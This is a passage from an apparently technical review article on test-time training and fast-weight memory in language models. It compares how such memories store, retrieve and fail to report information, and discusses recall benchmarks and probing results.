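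The model takes one gradient step for each group of about a thousand tokens, which attention can cover until the step is complete. Only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the blocks change. Tandon and colleagues left the other types of layer fixed because updating them made the outer loop unstable. Each of the blocks that change also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to preserve knowledge from training. The model also trains on its own output once it has generated enough to fill a group, so a long answer can change the weights that produce the rest of the answer.

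Researchers had long experimented with dynamic evaluation, which trains a finished language model further on the text it is processing. TTT-E2E adds an outer loop that chooses the starting weights so that the loss is low after these updates, whereas ordinary training makes it low before them. In a toy model without attention, dynamic evaluation barely helped, while TTT-E2E did almost as well as full attention.

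With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted text better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000. It needed a large enough memory to keep up with full attention on longer texts. In a model with 24 layers, updating six layers was enough, but updating one or three was not. TTT-E2E is still far worse than full attention at finding a particular detail in a long text. Tandon and colleagues compare it to a student who can't recall the first word of their first machine learning lecture but still understands the subject better for having attended.

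TTT-E2E has no keys, values or queries for this memory. Later tokens pass through the changed layers, as they would in a fine-tuned model. Its writes resemble fine-tuning more than those of any other system in this section, so evidence about fine-tuned models applies to it with the fewest extra assumptions.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted a method for models that developers have already trained. They update only the last matrix in selected feedforward layers. This matrix multiplies a vector of activations, z, which can serve as the key. The target, u, is a learned mixture of the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the tokens that come next, and the write is additive:

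W ← W + η u zᵀ

Suppose "Alder" is followed by "Street" early in a text. With the next token as its target, the write makes "Street" more likely when "Alder" comes up again, which Feng and colleagues prove for a simplified case. If the target were the current token, the write would only link "Alder" to itself. The method optimizes a substitute for next-token prediction, since the write doesn't use the model's final output or its loss. The model writes once per chunk, and chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best. To add the method to Qwen3-4B, an existing 4-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues had to train it further on about 35 billion tokens.

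*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) updates the same matrix with a different target. In its method, TTT-NTP, the target is a learned projection of the activations that the same feedforward layer receives at the next position. These activations already combine the next token with its context. At inference, the model first reads the whole prompt with the matrix unchanged. It then uses at most the last 8,192 tokens to compute, in a single calculation, the change to the matrix that best maps each z to its target, with a penalty on large changes. The model generates its answer with the altered matrix and the prompt's unchanged key-value cache, so a correct answer may come from the cache, the weights or both.

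The calculation has to be careful because the matrix also contributes to everything else the model does. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the calculation with a simple sum of outer products, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of long-text tasks fell from 59.7 to 12.6, compared with 55.8 for the original model. Frequent keys dominated the sum, and the outputs degenerated. The same kind of error in a separate memory would leave the original weights intact.

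The two papers disagree about how well In-Place TTT works. Feng and colleagues found that models using it scored higher on long texts than a model with the same extra training but no fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with TTT-NTP, using the same data and computation for both. In all four cases, In-Place TTT averaged below the original model and TTT-NTP averaged above it. The amount of extra training may explain part of the disagreement, since Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2 billion tokens and Feng and colleagues used 35 billion.

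### Clearing the memory or keeping it

As their designers use them, these systems normally start each new text with a fresh memory.

| System | Weights that change during reading | What a write optimizes | At the start of a new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | A small model inside each TTT layer | Returning the value for a key | Learned starting weights |
| Titans, ATLAS | A separate memory network | Returning values for keys; ATLAS uses a window of tokens | Typically a cleared memory |
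| LaCT | A small network in each layer | Aligning outputs with values, once per chunk | Learned starting weights |
| TTT-E2E | Feedforward layers in the last quarter of the blocks | Predicting the next token | Learned starting weights |
| In-Place TTT | Last matrix of selected feedforward layers | Aligning outputs with upcoming tokens | Weights from before the text |
| TTT-NTP | Last matrix of selected feedforward layers | Matching activations at the next position | Original weights, restored after each prompt |

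In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues prefer the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" because the memory stores and retrieves information within one context, while the outer-loop parameters and the starting state don't change. Once the memory is cleared, the model typically retains no new knowledge or skill. "Training" suggests a lasting change, which these systems, as described, don't produce. By the same standard, TTT-E2E also memorizes, even though its gradient steps are the kind a developer would use to fine-tune a model.

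As with the matrices of the previous section, the update rules don't require a reset, so an operator could carry the weights, and S for Titans, from one conversation to the next. Feng and colleagues reset their weights to prevent information from leaking between unrelated documents. Carrying information over might help a personal assistant, but in a service with many users it could bring one person's information into another person's conversation.

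The outer loop also does not prepare the model for a kept memory. It trains the slow weights to work with a memory that starts from W₀ and has read a text of limited length. After a hundred conversations, the memory could be far from anything that occurred in training. The slow decline that Di Nepi and colleagues saw after many passes is a small sign of what might go wrong. A developer could extend the outer loop to sequences of many conversations, but this would take much more compute.

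With In-Place TTT, the memory would be technically simple to keep. The altered matrix has the same shape as the original, so an operator could save the model as an ordinary file and run it with updates switched off. The fast weights would then be slow weights. The file would look like that of any fine-tuned model, and the text that changed the weights might no longer exist anywhere.

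## How far memory in weights differs from memory in activations

The format in which a layer stores its past is separate from the operation it uses to read that store. For the simplest fast weights, storing the past in weights rather than activations makes no difference to anything the model says. A person can scroll up through a conversation but learns nothing from reading a file of altered weights. That difference does not show that a model can report only what it holds in activations.

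### The same pairs as a list and as a matrix

Suppose a layer starts with an empty matrix and writes n pairs by addition:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Now multiply both sides by a query q. In each term, kᵀq is a single number, the dot product of a stored key with the query, so

W q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

The left side of the identity is how a fast-weight layer reads its matrix. The right side is attention without the softmax. The layer keeps every key and value, scores each key against the query, and adds up the values weighted by their scores. Schlag and colleagues derive the left side from the right by deleting the softmax from an attention layer and regrouping the multiplication. In the earlier example, the layer stored (2, 1) under the key (1, 0) and (0, 3) under (0.6, 0.8), which gave the matrix [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]]. For the query (0, 1), the two scores are 0 and 0.8,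 so attention without the softmax returns 0.8 × (0, 3) = (0, 2.4). Multiplying the matrix by the query gives the matrix's second column, which is also (0, 2.4).

Two language models with the same slow weights give the same answer to every question, apart from rounding errors, even if one keeps the whole list in every layer and reads it linearly while the other keeps only the matrices. Their first layers produce the same output for every token, so their second layers receive the same input, and so on up to the final probabilities. If the model with the matrices fails to mention the meeting when asked "What do you remember about this week?", so does the model with the list, although its list still contains a separate entry for "Tuesday". Irie and Gershman similarly point out that, without softmax, a list that grows forever has no more computing power than a matrix of fixed size.

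Developers run the same model in both forms. The list form lets a chip process all the tokens of a training text at once, and the matrix form keeps the computation per token constant when the model is in use. The model can report the same things in either form, but an engineer can find out more from the list, which shows that there were two writes and what each one contained.

The identity also holds for the delta rule if the list stores corrections instead of values. In the example, the correction for the second pair was (−1.2, 2.4), and adding it in proportion to its score gives the same result as reading the delta-rule matrix. Each correction depends on what the memory returned at the time, so this list doesn't directly show the values the text supplied.

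Ordinary training produces the same structure in slow weights. Each gradient step on a linear layer adds an outer product to its weights, a fact known since the 1960s. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) uses this fact to show that the trained layer's output equals the output of its initial weights plus unnormalized attention over every example it trained on.

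The key-value cache of an ordinary attention head can also be described as weights. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (Anokhin, Yasafova and colleagues, 2026) treats the cache as a small neural network with one hidden unit per stored pair. The keys are the weights leading into the hidden units, the values are the weights leading out, and softmax is the function between them. Every transformer has fast weights under this description. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) uses one statistical framework for both kinds of memory, in which a layer fits a function to the pairs it has seen and then evaluates that function at the query. Linear attention fits a linear function, while softmax attention uses a kernel smoother, which keeps all the pairs and averages the values of those nearest the query.

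### Test-time training as linear attention

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) extends the identity to memories that are small neural networks. It begins with four findings that did not fit the usual picture, in which a layer stores values under keys and later looks them up. The team worked mainly with LaCT, the large-chunk design from the previous section, using one version for text and another for generating new views of a scene. They also tested ViTTT, an image-recognition model.

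Giving a trained model extra gradient steps per write made its memory fit the key-value pairs better but made its predictions worse. Models did slightly better when they were retrained from scratch with the sign of every inner step reversed, so that each write pushed the memory away from the right value. LaCT's perplexity on text fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and ViTTT's accuracy rose from 79.3 to 79.6 percent. In the view-generating model, the queries and keys lay in different regions, so the layer read its memory with inputs unlike those it had used for writing. Replacing the query with the key did almost no harm, with a perplexity of 16.18 on text.

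Their explanation starts from the structure of the memory network. Let φ be its hidden layers and W the matrix of its last layer, so that the memory returns W φ(q) for a query q. A gradient step on one pair changes W by an outer product g φ(k)ᵀ, where g is the step size times the direction in which the output should move to lower the loss. After t tokens, a read gives

y = W₀ φₜ(q) + g₁(φ₀(k₁)·φₜ(q)) + … + gₜ(φₜ₋₁(kₜ)·φₜ(q))

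The subscript on φ is the number of tokens the hidden layers had processed at that point. The formula has the form of the identity above, with g in place of the value and φ(k) in place of the key, and momentum changes only the g's.

The anomalies then look less strange. LaCT's inner loss falls as the dot product between the output and the value grows, so g is a multiple of v. Reversing the sign makes it a multiple of −v, and the surrounding slow weights can undo the reversal because they train with it from the start. Extra steps create a different operation from the one the slow weights were trained to work with. Queries and keys pass through different versions of φ, so they need not resemble each other.

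The result requires a linear last layer with no bias and an inner loss that ties values to keys. Its basic form also requires one gradient step per write. The result does not apply to TTT-E2E, which trains on next-token prediction. Liu and colleagues expect it to hold for Titans and ATLAS, which satisfy the assumptions, but they did not test it on either model.

They also conclude that these layers do not memorize at test time, which goes further than the evidence. Linear attention is itself a memory for key-value pairs, and storing every value with its sign flipped loses no information. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves that for losses like LaCT's, a memory trained with reversed steps has an exact counterpart that uses normal steps and produces the same outputs, as long as the sign of the readout can change too. Equal performance after retraining therefore can't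 show that a layer stores nothing.

Hu also tested two trained TTT-Linear models on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Reversing the steps without retraining multiplied their perplexity by 203 and 135. Turning off the writes raised perplexity from 12.8 to 54.2 in the smaller model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the larger, so both depended heavily on what they wrote while reading. Removing only the part of each write that comes from the memory's current prediction raised perplexity by less than 3 percent. Unlike LaCT, these models use a squared-error loss, and the sign of the steps may matter more for them. A small classifier that Hu trained from scratch with that loss reached 79.5 percent accuracy with normal steps and 70.4 percent with reversed ones.

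The anomalies do undermine one external test of such a memory, which is to feed in the key for "meeting" and check whether the memory returns the stored value. In a model like LaCT, a good match would be weak evidence of what the rest of the network gets from the memory, because the network reads the memory with different inputs and may have learned to reinterpret the output. A better test would use the model's own queries and trace their effect on its answers.

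### Context as a change of weights

In an ordinary transformer, each block passes the output of attention to its feedforward part. Call the first matrix of that part M. Let a be attention's output for the current token without some earlier context, and a + d its output with that context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked for a change in M that would have the same effect as the context. The feedforward part has to receive M(a + d) when attention supplies only a, and the smallest change that achieves this is

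ΔM = (M d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔM by a gives M d, because aᵀa is ‖a‖². Suppose M is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and the context changes attention's output from a = (1, 0) to (1, 2). Then d is (0, 2), ΔM is [[0, 0], [2, 0]], and the altered matrix [[1, 0], [2, 1]] returns (1, 2) for the input (1, 0). The original matrix returns the same vector when the context is present. The change is a single outer product, like one write to a fast-weight matrix.

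The formula requires a to be nonzero. Real transformer blocks also add their input to their output, so the equivalence needs a second change, to a bias vector at the end of the block. With both changes, it extends to a whole stack of blocks. Dherin and colleagues confirmed this on a 10-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression problems, where the outputs with context and with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and leaves the analysis of models trained on language for later work.

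An equivalence of this kind is easy to construct, because any change in the input to a matrix can be rewritten, for that one input, as a change in the matrix. The transformer never computes ΔM, and since both a and d depend on the current token, every token needs a new one. An engineer could replace a document in the context window with a series of weight changes, one for each token of a question and its answer, and the model would answer as before, but the engineer would need the document to work out the changes.

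Fine-tuning makes one change to the weights that all later tokens share. Dherin and colleagues note that for transformer blocks in general, no single fixed change can reproduce the effect of a context exactly. They approximated that effect by fitting a fixed change to many sample queries, and on a one-layer model the approximation improved as the number of samples rose to 100. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a fine-tuned model to describe its training as well as it describes a document in its context window.

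Memory in weights and memory in activations are most alike in linear attention. The model first sums the outer products v kᵀ from the context into a fixed matrix, which is the fast-weight matrix of the previous sections. The current token matters only when that matrix is converted into ΔM. How closely a context resembles a stored weight change therefore depends on how the model processes it.

### What a matrix loses

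Softmax lets a layer single out one entry. The matrix [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]] mixes its two entries and returns (2, 2.8) for the query (1, 0). A query ten times as long returns (20, 28), which is larger but mixed in the same proportions. With softmax attention over the list, the longer query gives scores of 10 and 6 (ignoring the usual division by the square root of the key dimension), shares of 0.98 and 0.02, and an output of (1.96, 1.04), close to the stored value (2, 1). Once the pairs have merged into a matrix, the layer can't do this because it no longer has a separate score for each pair.

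A suitable query can sometimes avoid this. For example, the query (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the second key, so the matrix returns exactly (2, 1). Training may adjust the slow weights to produce such queries or to keep important keys apart, but only while the keys are few enough to be independent. Designers can also expand the keys and queries so that their dot products approximate the scores that softmax uses. According to Irie and Gershman, the approximation becomes exact only with infinitely many random features, and practical versions don't perform well.

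A matrix also loses its history. The two writes in the example are not the only way to arrive at [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]]. Writing (2, 2.8) under (1, 0) and (0, 2.4) under (0, 1) gives the same matrix:

[[2, 0], [2.8, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 2.4]] = [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]]

Infinitely many different pairs of writes can produce the same matrix, and when writes are added, their order doesn't affect the result. If two different texts produce the same matrix, and that matrix is all the model retains of them, every query will return the same result for both, so the model will say the same things about them. A detailed report of what it had read would be wrong for at least one of the texts. Training the model to report more accurately would not remove this limit.

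A list keeps the two histories distinct, but the model can use the difference only if its method of reading the list gives different results for them. With softmax, the query (10, 0) returns about (1.96, 1.04) for the first history and (2, 2.8) for the second. With linear reading, it returns (20, 28) for both.

A list of stored entries doesn't always preserve a separate record of each token. Anokhin and colleagues built a transformer whose cache has a fixed number of slots. An ordinary cache of fixed size drops its oldest key-value pair, but this model adds new material to the slots whose keys match best and then rescales them. With up to 128 slots, it predicted text better than similar models that drop the oldest pair. It also found a hidden item in prompts several times as long as its memory, though accuracy fell toward zero at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. Softmax can still pick out a single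 slot, but that slot may combine traces of many tokens.

The formula from Liu and colleagues shows why the effects of a write are hard to trace in a memory with hidden layers. The layer stores a key through the hidden layers as they are at the time of writing, but reads it through the hidden layers after all later writes have changed them. A passage about cooking can therefore change how strongly an old entry about a meeting responds to a query, even if nothing in the passage has a similar key. LaCT also rescales its weights after every update, so its last matrix is no longer a plain sum of writes. *WAM-TTT* (2026), which adapts a robot-control model by training a memory on videos of people, states that the decomposition into stored values and scores is exact for a linear memory, while a nonlinear memory replaces it with a learned readout.

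Designers may be able to avoid some of this difficulty. When Liu and colleagues updated only the last layer of LaCT's memory, perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93. Reducing the whole memory to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80. At least in these models, the parts that make the memory hardest to analyze contributed little to predictions.

### Four meanings of "inspect"

A model's ability to inspect its memory could mean any of four things: using stored content by sending the right query, listing what the memory contains, telling where content came from, or representing content as remembered rather than always known or guessed. The table shows how far each kind of memory allows the first three.

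| Memory | Using a content | Listing the contents | Telling where a content came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache read with softmax | Yes, often one entry at a time | Yes, by attending to one position after another | Often, from neighboring entries |
| List of pairs read linearly | Yes, mixed with other entries | An engineer can, the model can't | An engineer can; the model only if the values include the source |
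| Fast-weight matrix | Yes, mixed with other entries | Only the matrix as a whole, not the separate writes | Only if the values include the source |
| Memory network with hidden layers | Yes, in a way that later writes can alter | No general method | Only if the writes include the source |
| Fine-tuned slow weights | Yes, but without a separate query | No general method | Only if training taught the source, or someone kept the training data |

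Queries can recover the full contents of a fast-weight matrix. Reading [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]] with (1, 0) and then (0, 1) returns its two columns, and 64 such reads would recover a 64 by 64 matrix. These reads recover only the current state, which many different lists of stored entries could have produced. Whether a language model ever makes such a series of queries depends on its training, and next-token prediction does little to encourage it.

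With a softmax cache, the model can go through the entries in order, as it does when it quotes a paragraph. People can too, but mainly because they have the text. The cached vectors are "self-invented" patterns, just like those in a matrix. If an operator deleted the text and kept only the cache, a reader would see rows of numbers, but would at least know that each row belonged to one position in the text. According to *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026), softmax attention builds its network from the cached pairs without loss, while test-time training compresses them into a compact model.

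A model with a cache can find the source of a piece of information by attending to the words around it. If the window contains "Maria wrote: the meeting is on Tuesday", the name is a few entries away from the day. A fast-weight layer can supply the name only if it wrote the name too, for instance as part of the value for "meeting". Irie and colleagues used the rewriting they studied to trace a trained layer's predictions back to particular training examples, in small image classifiers and language models. But this method needs a stored copy of every example, which the weights alone do not provide. An operator who wants to trace what is in a model's fast weights therefore has to keep the text or a log of the writes.

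Whether a memory is stored in weights or in activations does not determine whether the model represents its content as remembered. An attention layer and a fast-weight layer both output a vector, which the block adds to the current token's vector. Nothing in the addition marks the result as coming from an earlier passage. For either kind of memory, training could teach the model to include such a mark in the values it stores, or to recognize retrieved material by some pattern in the activations. Without such a mark, a model asked when a meeting is might still answer "Tuesday" and add that the user had mentioned it. The answer would come from the memory, but the explanation could be a guess, since assistants usually learn about meetings from their users.

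## What can be recovered from a fast-weight memory

Researchers can test a fast-weight memory by checking whether it improves the model's predictions, by asking the model about what it has read, or by decoding the memory with an outside tool. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the others. Some models predict long texts well but can't find a number hidden in them. One small model recalled 32 facts almost perfectly from a matrix that its developer's tools failed to decode.

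### Good predictions, poor recall

The gap between prediction and recall is especially wide in TTT-E2E, the transformer that trains some of its feedforward layers on the text while its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. With 760 million parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens, its average loss was 2.805, compared with 2.827 for full attention. With 3 billion parameters, its loss stayed below that of full attention up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, a transformer with the same short attention window but no fast weights had the highest loss of all the models Tandon and colleagues compared.

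They also gave the larger models needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a short string in a long, unrelated text and ask the model to return it. In the simplest version the string is a pass key:

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text inside the 8,000-token window | Full attention | Short window, no fast weights | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
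| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's accuracy closely matches the share of the text inside its attention window. Attention finds the needle when it lies within the window, and the fast weights seem to add nothing when it lies outside. Two harder versions of the test, one with a number as the needle and one with a long random identifier, gave similar results. At 128,000 tokens, full attention found 86 percent of the numbers and 64 percent of the identifiers, TTT-E2E found 5 and 3 percent, and the short window alone found 5 percent of each.

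Adding fast weights made the worst model at prediction the best, but did not improve its recall. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant, and the needle in a recall test is deliberately irrelevant to the text around it. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about the same work, compares test-time training to updating a brain and retrieval from stored text to using a notepad, which is still needed when details matter. A needle test may underestimate how well a model remembers something like a meeting, because later parts of a conversation may depend on it.

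The lead in loss is also an imperfect measure of memory. Most of it comes from the early part of a text, and it appears within the first thousand tokens, before any fast weight has changed. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialize in the tokens just ahead because updates will adapt them to later ones. The model kept pace with full attention on longer texts only when enough layers were updating, which is better evidence that the fast weights retain something useful.

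Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, found a similar gap in models with 1.45 billion parameters whose TTT layers replace attention. The models' training losses were between 2.315 and 2.320, close to the 2.304 of an ordinary transformer. But in texts of 8,000 tokens, they retrieved a single needle only 15 to 21 percent of the time, against 92 percent for the transformer. At 4,000 tokens, the length of their training texts, they scored 46 to 53 percent against 99. At 1,000 tokens they reached 75 to 89 percent, so these fast weights do store details that the model can retrieve, though mostly over short distances.

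If a model also has attention, its low loss may not depend on the fast weights at all. When Tang and colleagues tested LaCT with an attention window of 512 tokens, a small version did slightly better without its fast-weight path, and a version with 930 million parameters did equally well with and without it. In contrast, when Hu turned off the fast-weight writes in TTT-Linear models, perplexity more than quadrupled.

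### A ladder of evidence

Better predictions can easily pass for proof that a model remembers. In a position paper from 2026, Song, Chen and colleagues, in *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, call this "evidence migration": results that support a modest claim get used to support a stronger one. They sort the evidence into three levels:

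- **S, for stream.** The model does better on the text or type of task it is adapting to, as measured by loss, accuracy on long texts or reward.
- **B, for bridge.** Targeted tests show that the model has stored or absorbed information, for instance because the right answer has become more probable after the source text is gone.
- **D, for deployment.** Something a user mentioned once changes what the model does later, without the original text. The tests should cover rephrased questions, delays, conflicting information and effects on unrelated answers.

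Song and colleagues graded 24 papers by the strongest claim each paper's results supported. They placed TTT layers, LaCT, In-Place TTT and TTT-E2E at level S. Methods that store a context in an adapter or absorb it into a model's parameters reached level B. They want any claim about an assistant's memory to rest on level D tests and on a comparison with saving the text and looking it up. They accept that many of these papers never claimed more than their results showed, and that compressing a text is a worthwhile goal in itself.

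They also tested whether a lower loss is enough for recall. They showed three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, a sentence containing a made-up access code. They made one gradient step on an adapter, removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the sentence fell by 0.97 to 1.22, and the loss on the correct answer by 0.50 to 0.67. Yet none of the models gave the right code for any of the 48 facts, whether the question was direct, rephrased or delayed.

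A fall of 0.5 in the loss multiplies a probability by about 1.6, which makes little difference if the code was already very improbable. The test also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so an answer can become much more likely and still never appear.

With a stronger update, the smallest model recalled 73 percent of the codes when asked directly and 54 percent when the question was reworded. But the update also damaged much of the model's other behavior, and the share of unrelated checks it passed fell from 98 to 10 percent.

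These results concern adapters on ordinary models, not fast weights. Unlike TTT-E2E, these models had no outer loop to prepare them for such updates, so the failure may not carry over. But the results do show that a change in weights can make an answer more probable without the model ever giving it. The simplest explanation is that one gradient step stored the answer only weakly. There was no evidence in the experiment of a separate barrier between what the weights store and what the model can report.

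### A state that probes could not read

In the opposite case, the model can recall a fact but an outsider can't find it. Larson (*Constant-Memory Recall*, 2026) trained a small network with two blocks, each with a 64 by 64 fast-weight matrix and a delta-rule update. Each text linked 32 tokens in a random cycle, so every token was the key for the next one. Part of each key was a fixed random vector for that token. The network had to name the token that followed a given one. Larson scored the answer only against the 32 tokens in the text, so guessing would be right 3.1 percent of the time. Across three training runs, accuracy averaged 99.95 percent. It stayed above 99.8 percent when filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens, though the filler added no new pairs to interfere with the old ones.

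Larson then set one block's matrix to zero after the network had read the pairs but before it received the question. Zeroing the first block's matrix reduced accuracy to 0.0339, 0.0012 and 0.0002 in the three runs, while zeroing the second block's matrix left it at 0.9949 or higher. The answers therefore depended on the first matrix. Two of the three low scores are far below chance, which suggests that the damaged network consistently gave certain wrong answers instead of answering at random.

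Larson looked for the stored values with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict information from a network's internal numbers. The probes received the result of reading one of the matrices with a query and had to predict the vector for the correct answer. Larson measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were between 0.12 and 0.17, barely above the 0.10 to 0.11 of controls trained on shuffled answers. A probe of the activations just before the output layer reached 0.894.

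Larson warns that the failure of these probes does not show that the matrix stores its contents nonlinearly, or even that every linear readout would fail. The probes may have used the wrong query or too few examples, or the later layers may be essential for turning the stored pattern into an answer. An auditor who relied on these probes could have concluded that the matrix was empty, although erasing it destroyed the network's recall.

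Other probes have succeeded on an easier task. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) tested Mamba, which has a fixed-size state, on "flagged" and "unflagged" lists of people and their professions. Probes used all the numbers in a layer's state to pick the right profession from 20 options. Both the probes and the model did better on the flagged lists. The paper concludes that the model's errors came from failing to store the information properly rather than from failing to read it. Choosing among 20 options is much easier than reconstructing a whole vector, which may explain some of the difference from Larson's results.

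An outside tool can also access parts of the state that the model never reads. *ReaDy* (2026) proves that when a matrix is read with a known set of queries, the results determine what a new query would return only if the new query is a linear combination of the old ones. For example, suppose every query to the matrix [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]] from earlier sections is a multiple of (1, 0). Each read then returns a multiple of the first column, (2, 2.8). Changing the second column from (0, 2.4) to (5, −1) would not affect any read, but anyone who looked at the matrix would notice it.

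If a request to schedule a call produced the query (0, 1) and a question about memory produced (1, 0), the second column would affect the schedule but not the report. A real model reads many matrices with different queries for every token, so another head may well read what one head misses. A probe of the state can't show which queries a trained model produces.

### Slots that lead back to tokens

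Designers can make a fast-weight memory easier to trace. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) replaced the single matrix with 262,144 slots, each of which holds one value vector. The layer splits a query into halves and compares each half with 512 half-keys. These 1,024 comparisons are enough for it to find the eight best matches among all 262,144 slots and read them. After each chunk of text, normally 512 tokens, it updates the values in the slots it has read, so that a query retrieves information about the token that came next.

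Because each write affects only a few slots, Zhao and Jones could trace what the model read from memory to the tokens that had written it. In one example, the model read a text of about 4,000 tokens containing several identifiers, each followed by a six-digit number, and had to return the number for one identifier. For each digit of the answer, they looked up the latest token written to every slot the model used, and the words around it. Most of the slots led back to the right digit in the right number. Some led to other numbers or to unrelated phrases, but the model still gave the correct answer by combining 16 slots from two layers.

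The slots hold only vectors, so labeling them with words requires the original text or a record of the writes. Even then, a label can be incomplete, because the layer averages the updates when several tokens write to the same slot. An outsider can also examine the gate that controls how much of the retrieved value the layer uses. When the model read an encyclopedia article about the company Sakana AI, which was not in its training data, the gate in the upper memory layer opened mainly for names of people and organizations. The individual entries in Larson's matrices have no comparable labels.

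A clear trace doesn't guarantee reliable recall. Model versions without full attention often found fewer than 10 percent of the needles after reading a text once. A second reading raised this above 50 percent in many cases, and further readings above 70 percent. Lack of space did not cause the low score after one reading, since the slow weights and the number of slots stayed the same throughout.

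Models with unrestricted attention learned to keep their gates nearly closed, so they made little use of the memory slots. When Zhao and Jones limited attention to 512 tokens during 90 percent of training, the models began to rely on their fast weights. This barely changed perplexity but made a larger difference on the needle tests, so perplexity again gave little indication of recall.

Zhao and Jones also let the fast weights keep changing while a model read about four million tokens from each of six fields, including law, medicine and mathematics. The model's predictions in a field improved after it read text from that field, but the improvement often disappeared as it read text from later fields. New writes replaced old ones, and the design had no mechanism for choosing which older material to protect.

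### Whether training can improve recall

A matrix of fixed size can store only a limited amount, but this limit does not explain every retrieval failure. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the number of associations a layer can retrieve grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. If this trend holds at the scale of a language model, one layer could retrieve thousands of associations from a text of 16,000 tokens. Ordinary text requires more storage because the layer writes something for every token, but lack of space alone is a weak explanation for losing a single pass key in a text of that length.

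The paper's linear-attention model did not reliably learn to copy passages from its context during standard language-model training, although a softmax model did. After fine-tuning on copying, the linear model could reproduce long passages accurately. Its fast weights could already support this kind of recall, but predicting ordinary text had not trained the slow weights to use them that way.

A model can also fail to use information it still has. Larson trained ordinary transformers on the same 32-pair task, with a key-value cache that kept every entry. The transformers stayed near chance in all eleven configurations, including one with 44.6 million parameters, and Larson could not establish why. This failure rules out a fair comparison between the two designs.

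Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, divides retrieval failures into storage (whether the memory contains the item), addressing (whether a query finds it) and readout (whether it affects the answer). The experiments used TTT models with 15.8 million parameters, which had to return eight-digit pass keys from children's stories. The basic model never produced a whole key. Swamynathan added a cache for tokens that the fast weights predicted badly, then forced the pass key into it so that storage could not fail. The model still got at most 17.4 percent of the digits right, compared with 10 percent by chance. Extra training raised the share of attention on the correct entries from 6 to 15 percent, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

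An earlier version of that paper reported large gains from the cache. Swamynathan retracted that claim after finding that the code scored each prediction one position too late, when the correct token was already in the input. With this error, a model reached 100 percent accuracy even when the answer appeared nowhere in the preceding text. In a recall test, the answer must be available only from the memory under study.

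The standard training objective rewards recall only when an old fact helps predict later text. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, added questions that reward it directly. They further trained existing models on event logs from simple text games in which objects move between rooms and containers. For LaCT and DeltaNet, most questions came at least 4,096 tokens and 16 events after the relevant fact. Some questions were about unchanged facts and others were about facts that had changed, so a model had to give a key's latest location, not its first. Each question branched off from the main text and was then discarded, so its answer could not help with later questions.

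The update rules and the size of the memory stayed the same. Only the slow weights changed, and with them the way the model writes, keeps and reads its fast weights. The comparison models received further training on the same logs without the questions. Kim and Kothari tested both groups on BABILong, which hides simple reasoning problems in long texts, and on single-needle retrieval:

| Model | BABILong, logs only | BABILong, with questions | Needles, logs only | Needles, with questions |
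|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | 25.6% | 31.1% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 21.2% | 22.5% | 80.2% | 83.5% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 22.6% | 27.2% | 68.8% | 75.8% |

RWKV-7, another model with delta-rule memory, was trained with different settings and tested on longer texts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. DeltaNet's gain on BABILong is small enough to be due to chance. On further tests, DeltaNet improved at answering questions about documents and tracking variables, but got worse at retrieving several values at once. At 8,000 tokens, its BABILong score rose from 4.8 to 9.6 percent.

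Kim and Kothari can't say how much the delay itself contributed. Questions also teach a model how to phrase an answer and when to stop. Their experiments comparing delayed with immediate questions had mixed results, and they ran each version only once. Still, the gains and the copying results together suggest that poor recall is partly a product of training rather than a fixed property of fast weights. The questions in the games were about the world, such as where a key was, and not about what the models had stored or how they had come to know it.

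## Human memory that guides behavior without being reported

Saying where a key is and knowing that one has read about it are different abilities, and brain damage can impair one without the other. A memory guides behavior without being reported if a past event changes what a person does, compared with someone who never experienced it, but the person answers a fair question about the event no better than by guessing. Researchers in this field mostly disagree about what makes a question fair.

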